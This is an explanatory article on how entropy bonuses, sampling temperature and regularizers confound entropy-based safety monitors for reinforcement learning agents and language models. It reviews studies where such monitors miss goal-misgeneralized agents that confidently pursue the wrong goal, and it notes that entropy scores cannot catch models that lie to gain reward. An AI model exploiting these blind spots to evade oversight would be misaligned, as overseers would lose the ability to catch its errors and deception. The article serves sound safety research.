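# Entropy bonuses, temperature and regularizers as confounders of uncertainty-based safety monitors

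## What is output entropy, and why would it reveal an unfamiliar situation?

In many AI systems, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible output, such as each move in a game or each possible next word. The system then picks the most likely option or draws one at random according to these probabilities. Output entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely.

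If a network gives concentrated probabilities where its training has prepared it and scattered ones elsewhere, safety engineers can use high entropy as an easily computed warning that the system has met something new or is about to make a mistake. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an entropy score for warning users about invented answers and for refusing the questions most likely to produce them. For agents, which take actions as well as write, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a high uncertainty score triggers a clarifying question, a stop or a handover to a human.

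Output entropy depends on how familiar the input is, but also on factors unrelated to familiarity. These include a bonus that rewards a learning agent for staying random, a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model, and the temperature at which a server samples words.

### From raw scores to entropy

The last layer of the network gives each option a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

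pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Shannon entropy then condenses the probabilities into one figure:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Some papers use base 2 and report bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a robot can turn left, go straight or turn right, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and an entropy of 0.83 nats. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 put almost 98% on the left turn, and the entropy drops to 0.13 nats. Three equal logits give each option a probability of one third, and the entropy reaches its maximum for three options, ln 3 or 1.10 nats. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding ten to all of them changes nothing. Doubling 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 widens the gaps and cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 nats, even though the order of preference stays the same.

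The formula applies to any list of options with probabilities. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, the agent's policy gives a probability for each action in each situation, and the entropy of those probabilities is called the policy entropy. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) applies the formula to a language-model agent with 17 possible actions (16 tool calls and a reply to the user), so the maximum entropy is ln 17, or 2.83 nats. The paper also cautions that entropy measures how the probability is spread across the actions, not which action is most likely, and this is true of every entropy score. An agent that gives a 95% probability to checking a booking can have the same entropy as one that gives 95% to cancelling it.

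A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from its whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the entropy at each step can be at most 11.8 nats. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) scores a whole answer by averaging the entropy over its tokens. Commercial interfaces typically return only the top 20 or so probabilities at each step, but this loses little information. In 180,000 tokens from one Mistral model, the median probability left outside the top ten was below one in ten thousand. Averaging loses more information, because a single uncertain token, such as the year in an otherwise routine sentence, barely changes the average. A second version of the paper's score therefore also includes the largest entropy values along the answer.

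Another defect of token entropy is that it counts differences in wording. If a model answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" a third of the time each, the entropy over those strings is 1.10 nats, even though every answer names the same city. Semantic entropy avoids this problem. To compute it, Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to a question, group those that imply each other, and compute entropy over the groups. The three Paris answers form one group, so their entropy is zero. But the grouping can go wrong, as when the procedure treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers in one of their examples and raised a false alarm.

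### The hypothesis behind the monitors

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) explained in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* why entropy should track familiarity in reinforcement learning agents. Acting well mostly means acting non-randomly, so training should lower the entropy in situations the agent meets during training and leave it higher in all others. If every familiar state had lower entropy than every unfamiliar one, a single cut-off would separate them perfectly, but they expected some overlap in practice.

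The same expectation is common elsewhere in machine learning. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends model uncertainty as the best way to detect novel inputs, and gives the entropy of the predictions as one possible way to score it. For language models, the usual expectation is that a model that has the answer gives it consistently and with high probability, while a model without it spreads its probability over guesses.

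Ordinary training lowers entropy on familiar inputs, but it does nothing to raise entropy, or keep it high, on inputs that never occur in training. Because the same weights process both, the low entropy can carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They point to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so the classifier rarely spreads probability evenly, even when the input is meaningless.

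### Scoring a monitor

A monitor computes a score while the system runs and triggers a warning, a refusal or a request for help when the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of cases of interest that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes detection performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random case of interest scores above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well entropy detects wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and question sets, and measured an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic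 entropy and 0.691 for the entropy of the word sequences.

A monitor with a decent AUROC can still be useless as an alarm when the cases it should detect are rare. Suppose it detects 80% of novel inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%, and one input in a thousand is novel. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 80 novel ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so about one alarm in 63 is correct.

Calibration is a separate property. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If 60 answers have 90% confidence and 45 of them are right, the gap is 15 points. If another 40 have 60% confidence and 24 are right, the gap is zero, and the ECE over all 100 answers is 0.09. Sanz-Guerrero and von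 der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Such a model has an AUROC of 0.5.

A poorly calibrated score can still rank inputs well. The digit classifier's 91% confidence on noise is far too high as a probability, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the same confidence separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits scored even higher. Whether bad calibration matters depends on how the system uses the score. One rule, which Lin and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper by Chow, assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and λ to abstaining, and abstains whenever the top probability is below 1 − λ. At λ = 0.2, the system answers only when it is at least 80% confident.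 This rule needs accurate probabilities, even if the scores rank inputs well. Entropy in nats is not a probability, so a system has to convert it before applying such a rule.

### What else spreads the probabilities

Even when training and serving settings don't distort entropy, it can be high for several reasons. The model may lack the answer, the question may have many good answers, or an agent may face two equally good actions, such as two equally short paths around a table.

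*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) isolates some of these causes in language models. It presents 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer without clarification. The study ran 16 uncertainty scores on five models. Scores rose when a question had several valid answers, even if the model answered correctly, because N equally good answers each get a probability of 1/N and therefore a score of ln N. On vague questions, the models mostly settled on one reading and answered confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for plain errors.

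Both effects damaged the rankings. On a scale where 0 is random rejection of answers and 1 is ideal rejection, average token entropy scored 0.59 on single-answer questions and 0.41 on those with several valid answers. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which does not help when the valid answers differ in meaning.

An agent's entropy can be high because of something close to indifference between options. *ExpSeek* (2026) uses entropy to decide when a web-browsing agent should receive help. Entropy separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.72 for steps that deliver an answer, but only 0.62 for intermediate steps. The intermediate AUROC was lower because an agent that is exploring several routes has high entropy even when every route is sensible.

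Researchers usually divide these causes into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, such as noise or several valid answers, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that is given text in a language with few written resources. A novelty monitor is meant to detect epistemic uncertainty, but output entropy includes both kinds.

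To separate them one needs more than one model. Let several models, all consistent with the training data, predict the same case, and average their predictions. The entropy of the average then splits exactly:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between them

The models' average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement, technically a mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models each give heads and tails 50%. Their averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If instead one model is certain of heads and the other of tails, the averaged prediction and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement. A deployed language model is normally a single model, so, as Lin and colleagues note, the disagreement term is zero by construction and the decomposition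 counts missing knowledge as noise in the task.

The division between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other in cases like the two certain, opposed models. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum there if it means disagreement, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still under consideration, since only two remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates often carry much the same information.

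### Novelty, error and unsafe behaviour

Much of the literature conflates three things a monitor might be used to detect: novelty (an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data), error (a wrong output) and unsafe behaviour (a harmful output).

A model can cope well with a new input and fail on a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should be judged on the wrong predictions it catches. In their experiments, comparing monitors on how well they detected novelty did not identify the best detector of errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply the distinction to aircraft that find the runway by camera. Their scheme has separate monitors for flight outside the intended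 operating conditions, for images unlike the training data, and for signs that the model itself is failing.

Entropy detects novelty less reliably than its popularity suggests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) observes that a classifier's entropy measures doubt about which known label applies, not about whether any label does. A network that sorts cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a dog. Familiar photographs that show several objects, however, get high entropy because several labels fit. In the paper's tests, the usual scores separated such photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

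For language models, the overlap between novelty and error is larger. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) reports that hallucinations, which are fluent false statements, are especially common on questions beyond the training data, such as those about later events. It also notes an exception, which is that models repeat falsehoods from their training data with low uncertainty. Entropy is defined without reference to harm, so an agent can take a damaging action in a familiar setting with near-certainty. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly state that their score cannot detect models that lie in pursuit of a reward.

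### Level shifts and rank changes

A confounder is anything that changes a monitor's score for reasons other than the novelty or error the monitor should detect. The harm to the monitor depends on how the scores change. A level shift raises or lowers every input's score but keeps the inputs in the same order, while a rank change alters which inputs score higher than others. The invented scores below, in nats, show the difference for a monitor that raises an alarm above 1.0.

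| Input | Original | All scores halved | Familiar 3 and novel 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Familiar 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Familiar 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Familiar 4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Novel 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Novel 2 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Novel 3 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Novel 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Novel inputs above 1.0 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
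| Familiar inputs above 1.0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

There are sixteen ways to pair a novel input with a familiar one. In the original column, the novel input scores higher in fifteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.94. Halving every score silences the alarm but doesn't change any of the sixteen comparisons, so an evaluation that reports only AUROC would miss the failure. A new threshold of 0.5 fully restores the monitor. The swap is worse, even though the alarm still sounds, because the novel input now scores higher in only twelve comparisons. Any threshold low enough to catch three novel inputs also flags two familiar ones, whereas the original monitor flagged no familiar inputs.

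Real confounders rarely scale every score equally, as halving does. Dividing all logits by the same number, for instance, changes each input's entropy by a different factor and can reorder the inputs. A confounder can also affect one group more than another. If only the novel scores in the table were halved, the AUROC would fall from 0.94 to 0.69, even though the order within each group would stay the same.

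## How does an entropy bonus set the entropy of a reinforcement learning agent?

Many reinforcement learning agents are trained with an entropy bonus, a reward term that grows with the policy's entropy, or the randomness of its actions. The designer sets the weight of this term with the entropy coefficient, α. A monitor that treats policy entropy as a sign of unfamiliarity therefore relies on a quantity that the designer has partly chosen. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists aiding exploration, signalling uncertainty and diagnosing failures among the roles of entropy in the field, and stresses that more entropy is not always better.

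### Why designers reward randomness

An agent learns only about the actions it tries. Suppose a robot finds a slow route to its charging station early in training, and the updates push the probability of that route close to one. The robot then almost never tries a faster route, so no later experience corrects the mistake. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping some probability on the alternatives.

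Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added entropy maximization to REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. Their variant did especially well on hierarchically organized tasks. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same technique with deep networks and found that it kept agents from settling too early on poor deterministic policies. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found a possible benefit beyond exploration: in some environments, a higher-entropy policy makes the optimization problem smoother, which allows larger learning steps.

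The bonus is optional in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a coefficient of 0.01 for Atari games and no bonus when comparing versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks. So you can't tell whether an agent had a bonus just from knowing it was trained with PPO.

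Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm common in robotics, gives entropy a larger role. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes its aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible".

### Present entropy and future entropy

The bonus in PPO rewards entropy in the agent's current state. SAC belongs to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which treats entropy like any other reward and adds it up over the future:

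J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ))) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, H(π(·|sₜ)) is the policy's entropy in the state at that step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Under this objective, the agent also gains by moving to states where it can act randomly without losing much reward. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) calls the one-step bonus "naive" because it ignores how the current action affects later entropy. In the paper's Atari tests, with a coefficient of 0.01, counting future entropy gave equal or slightly better scores.

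With a larger coefficient, the future term can change which states the agent visits. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a toy problem in which an agent twice picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, where the reward is 1 if the second number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. Zero or a positive first number leads to a bad state, where the reward is always −1.

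An agent that maximizes only reward should go to the good state. At α = 1, however, the entropy bonus makes the bad state worth more. In the bad state the agent can choose uniformly from an interval of width 2, which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the state is worth −1 + 0.69 = −0.31 (ignoring the discount). In the good state it has to stay within an interval of width 0.2, which has an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats, so the state is worth 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one.

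Zhang and colleagues argue that difficult control tasks often require a narrow set of actions at critical moments, so a good policy has low entropy there. Once the agent has lost control, all actions lead to similarly poor outcomes, and the entropy bonus favours spreading probability over them. An entropy monitor on such an agent would give no warning during the critical moments and might raise the alarm only once recovery was impossible.

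### The policy that the bonus favours

The effect of α on entropy follows from a short calculation for a single state. Let Q(a) be the value of action a, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, Q also includes the entropy bonuses from later states. The agent looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π)

Now define a candidate policy π\* by taking the softmax of the action values divided by α:

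π\*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ_b exp(Q(b)/α)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = α ln π\*(a) + α ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

α ln Z − α Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/π\*(a))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π\*, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel derive a more general version in the same way. Written for a state s, the optimum is

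π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

A one-step bonus leads to the same form wherever training settles, except that Q then counts rewards alone.

The optimal policy is thus a softmax with logits Q/α, so its entropy depends only on the gaps between the action values, divided by α. Neither the number of times the agent has visited the state nor the state's similarity to the training data appears in the formula.

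### A familiar corridor and a novel junction

In a state with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the optimal policy at α = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Its entropy is 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10. At α = 0.1, the best action gets more than 99% of the probability and the entropy is 0.04 nats. The agent has the same information about the state in both cases. The table gives the optimal entropy in nats for this state and four others.

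| State | Action values | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar junction | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Familiar corridor, all actions equal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Two good routes and a bad one | 1, 1, 0 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| One good route and two slightly worse | 1, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| Novel junction, one value far too high | 5, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The corridor might be wide enough for the robot to keep to the left, the middle or the right and arrive at the same time. The policy's entropy there is at the maximum for every α, however often the robot has driven through it. At the novel junction, the network that estimates action values has extrapolated badly and given one action a value of 5, so the policy gives that action almost all the probability. An entropy monitor therefore scores the familiar corridor as more uncertain than the novel junction, and any threshold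 that flags the junction also flags the corridor.

Changing α can change how states rank by entropy, as well as shift the level of the scores. At α = 1 the state with two slightly worse routes has higher entropy than the state with two equally good ones, but at α = 0.1 it has lower entropy. As α falls, entropy disappears wherever one action is even slightly better than the rest but persists wherever the best actions tie. A monitor tested on an agent with one coefficient may therefore rank states differently on an agent with another, even if both agents have identical action values. Rescaling the rewards has the same effect, since doubling every reward doubles the gaps between action values, which is equivalent to halving α.

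The softmax formula does not account for what an agent could learn by trying an action. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses among many actions. The first gives a reward of 1, the second either always gives +2 or always gives −2, with equal odds, and the rest give slightly less than 1. A single try would reveal which reward the second action gives, so an agent with many rounds ahead should try it immediately. But its expected reward is zero, so the softmax makes it the least likely choice. With ten other actions and α = 0.1, the agent picks it about once in 220,000 rounds.

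The policy and its entropy would be the same if long experience had shown that the second action always pays zero, so the entropy bonus carries no information about epistemic uncertainty. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the same criticism of the standard argument that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a form of statistical inference.

Novelty can still affect entropy indirectly. If a network gives all actions similar values until training separates them, unfamiliar states will have small value gaps and high entropy, as Sedlmeier and colleagues expected. But this depends on how the network generalizes, and the bonus does not cause it.

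### Tuning α to a target

Choosing α by hand is awkward because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards, and the rewards an agent collects grow as it improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the algorithm choose. The designer sets a target entropy H̄, and SAC looks for the policy with the highest reward whose average entropy is at least H̄. It adjusts α during training by taking small steps that reduce

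J(α) = α × (average entropy − H̄)

Reducing J lowers α when average entropy is above the target, which makes the policy less random, and raises α when average entropy is below the target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes α as a Lagrange multiplier, which in effect sets the penalty for violating the entropy constraint, and reports that modern versions of SAC usually tune α this way.

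If the agent fully observes its situation, some deterministic policy earns the most reward, so any entropy above the minimum normally reduces reward. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore expect average entropy to end up at the target. The average is then useless as evidence of familiarity or competence, because a skilled agent and a mediocre one with the same target will have about the same average entropy over the states they visit. If a developer raises the target, average entropy rises too, so a monitor with a fixed threshold will raise more alarms even if the environment has not changed.

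Only differences in entropy between states can still carry information. Haarnoja and colleagues deliberately allowed these differences because they wanted the policy to be more random where the best action is unclear and nearly deterministic where one action is plainly better. But because the states share a target, the entropy in one state also depends on the others and how often the agent visits them. Suppose an agent has a target of 0.6 nats and visits only the corridor and the familiar junction from the table. If it spends half its time in the corridor, where entropy is always 1.10 nats, the junction has to average 0.10 nats to meet the target. If it spends a tenth of its time there, the junction's entropy is 0.54 nats. The action values at the junction are the same in both cases, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from how often the agent visits the corridor.

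### Continuous actions

A robot usually chooses quantities such as torques or angles rather than items from a list. The entropy of a continuous distribution replaces the sum with an integral:

H = −∫ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) da

The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, unlike that of a discrete one. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. The entropy also depends on the units. Converting a steering angle from radians to degrees multiplies the width by 57.3, which adds 4.05 nats to the entropy in every state and leaves the differences between states unchanged.

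Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to the negative of the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six controls. For a normal distribution, the entropy in each dimension is 1.42 + ln σ, where σ is the standard deviation. An average of −1 nat per dimension therefore corresponds to a σ of about 0.09, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. The target is a rule of thumb that depends on that scale. For safety-critical control, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests tuning the target more conservatively, which would also change the monitor's readings.

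SAC draws a number from a normal distribution and passes it through the tanh function, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, most strongly near the limits. With σ = 0.1, the action's entropy is about −0.9 nats when the distribution is centred on 0, but about −3.5 nats when it is centred on 2 (an action of 0.96 after tanh). A driving agent therefore looks much more certain when it steers hard to one side than when it drives straight, even though σ is the same. A monitor that used the entropy of the normal distribution, before tanh is applied, would give both states the same score.

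At test time, Haarnoja and colleagues had the agent take the mean action instead of sampling one. Policy entropy then describes a distribution that the agent no longer samples from.

### Bonuses that change during training

Designers often want more exploration early in training and more precise actions later, so they reduce the randomness on a schedule. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) lowers SAC's target entropy as training proceeds, and *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also uses a falling target. Entropy in familiar states then declines partly because the target was lowered, so the decline doesn't prove that the agent has mastered those states. An entropy threshold set on an early version of the agent will also be too high for a later one.

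In an extreme case, the schedule determines the entropy completely. When Schulman and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to run and steer towards targets, they lowered the logarithm of the standard deviation steadily from −0.7 to −1.6 on a preset schedule. The entropy in each action dimension therefore fell from 0.72 to −0.18 nats over training. At any given moment, it was the same in every state, including positions the humanoid had never encountered, so it would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 as a novelty detector.

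### When high entropy is reassuring

High entropy can even mean an agent is well prepared for change. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The robot trained for reward alone always used one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got past it.

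They also proved that maximum-entropy training optimizes a lower bound on worst-case performance over a set of changes to the environment's behaviour. The size of that set is at least the policy's entropy. The result requires training on a more pessimistic version of the reward, and in experiments they found robustness only with fairly large values of α.

This undermines the monitor's assumption that a more random agent is less competent, because higher entropy can instead mean that the agent is more robust. An agent with several workable routes has high entropy and can still succeed if one is blocked, while an agent that has memorized a single route has low entropy and may fail at the first obstacle. The theorem concerns average entropy over whole episodes, so it does not show that any particular high-entropy state is safe.

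A policy with this kind of robustness can also handle novel conditions without error. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours. It then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and descended stairs without further training, which they credit to entropy maximization. A perfect novelty detector would have raised an alarm each time, although the robot needed no help.

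### Where the derivation stops

Trained networks only approximate the ideal policy that the formula describes. The proof that SAC's updates reach the optimal policy assumes a finite set of actions and a separate table entry for every state, but real agents use neural networks that share weights across states. The values that go into the softmax are also estimates, and they can be wrong even in familiar states.

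The shape of the policy adds another error. SAC commonly uses a normal distribution, which has one peak before the tanh step. If an agent can pass a table equally well on the left or the right, the ideal policy has two peaks. SAC fits its policy by minimizing a KL divergence that heavily penalizes putting probability on actions the ideal policy avoids, such as driving into the table, so the fitted policy tends to cover only one side. If the peaks are equal and well separated, the fitted policy's entropy is then too low by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Agents that choose from a list of actions avoid this problem, because a softmax can represent any set of probabilities.

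The largest gap in the derivation is that no term of the objective applies to states the agent has never visited. Even the entropy target is an average over visited states. Entropy could therefore still rise in unfamiliar states, and only tests on trained agents can show how often it does.

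## How well does policy entropy detect unfamiliar states in trained agents?

In an early direct test, policy entropy detected novelty modestly well, and it got worse as the agent learned. In a later experiment, agents used entropy to decide when to call for help, and calling at random moments worked better. Neither experiment varied the entropy bonus, so they show how well the signal works in particular agents, but not how much of its poor performance the bonus causes.

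### A classifier built from policy entropy

Sedlmeier and colleagues turned their hypothesis into a detector called PEOC (policy entropy out-of-distribution classifier), which uses the policy entropy as its novelty score. It needs no fitting and no examples of novel states. They tested it on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past enemies, obstacles and chasms to reach a coin at the far right of the level. The agent sees only the screen. A generator can produce any number of new levels.

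The researchers trained 40 agents with PPO for 2.5 million steps each, giving each agent a different set of four levels. They kept only the eight that converged on the maximum reward, since a developer would deploy only the best. Each of the eight then played its own four levels to produce familiar states and freshly generated levels to produce novel ones. The test set for each agent contained about 20,000 states, half familiar and half novel.

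The researchers computed entropy from two snapshots of each agent, taken after the first and last of 150 training updates. They also fitted three detectors that use only the images. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and should rebuild novel ones badly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to tell familiar images from artificially generated outliers.

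| Detector | Median AUROC over eight agents |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after one update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Policy entropy at the end of training | 0.63 |

The early snapshot's AUROCs were fairly consistent, between 0.71 and 0.78. The final policy's ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.76. AUROC also obscures performance at low false-alarm rates, which matters most when novelty is rare. For one of the eight agents, the autoencoder caught more than 40% of the novel states with no false alarms, a result not apparent from its median AUROC.

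### Why more training made detection worse

If training lowers entropy in familiar states and leaves it higher elsewhere, the final policy should separate familiar from unfamiliar states better than a policy that has had one update. Entropy in familiar states did fall steadily as the agents' rewards rose. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models, where reinforcement learning lowers token entropy more on problems the model was rewarded for than on problems it never saw. But in CoinRun, familiar and unfamiliar states became harder to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that entropy fell in the new levels too.

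The AUROC fell from 0.74 because the order of the states by entropy changed between snapshots. Both snapshots were tested on the same states, so an equal fall in entropy across all of them would have left the AUROC unchanged.

Sedlmeier and colleagues suspect that the features inside the network changed during training. They suggest that the image-processing layers first learn general features of the scene, which happen to distinguish old levels from new ones, and that the network later specializes in features that help the agent win. They did not test this explanation.

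The agents may also have learned to cope with parts of the new levels. PEOC's test counts every state from a new level as novel, even though flat ground there may look much like flat ground in a training level. If an agent confidently runs to the right across both, its low entropy is appropriate. The researchers ask how PEOC behaves when a policy generalizes well, but leave the question open.

The entropy bonus is a third candidate. After one update, a bonus has barely affected the policy, while after 150 updates the policy reflects the balance between reward and bonus. Comparing the two snapshots mixes the effect of longer training with the effect of whatever bonus the agents had. Separating these effects would require a second set of agents trained with a different bonus coefficient.

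The strong result for the early snapshot is also less useful than it looks. To use it, a developer would have to run a nearly untrained network alongside the deployed agent, and that network's entropy would not measure the deployed agent's uncertainty. For a monitor that reads the deployed policy, the relevant figure is 0.63.

### Asking for help too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also ran an experiment in CoinRun, testing whether an agent can use its uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. A PPO agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right, then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever its uncertainty crossed a threshold, a supervisor agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose its next action. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and every other outcome earned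 nothing.

They tried five scores based on the agent's action probabilities and logits: entropy, the highest probability, the highest logit, and the probability and logit of the action the agent sampled. To set thresholds, they recorded each score at every step in the training levels and took percentiles. For example, an agent might ask for help whenever its entropy was higher than in 80% of those steps. They compared methods at equal rates of asking for help, so that no method could look better just by asking more often.

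All five scores led to more reward than no help, and none differed significantly from the others. But an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did significantly better than agents using any of the five scores.

Recordings of the runs suggest why entropy did worse than random asking. The agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin in the middle of a level. Most of its requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, when help was of little use. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did better because it brought in the supervisor at the beginning and middle of the level, when a few good actions could still steer the agent to the coin. Because of this poor timing, entropy also did worse than a score with no information would have, since such a score would have performed about as well as random asking.

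The alarm at the wall was correct in a narrow sense. During training, the coin lay next to the wall and touching the coin ended the level, so the agent had hardly any experience of standing at the wall with no coin there. Entropy rose in this new situation, as the hypothesis predicts, but it mostly did not rise in response to the coin being in the middle of the level, which was also new.

### Confident novelty

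The moved coin in CoinRun is a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

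This kind of failure is hard for an entropy monitor to detect because the agent has no trouble choosing actions. It has learned that running right earns reward, and it can still do so as smoothly as before. Langosco and colleagues saw the same consistency in a maze, where they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They did not measure entropy in either game, so low entropy is an inference from the behaviour.

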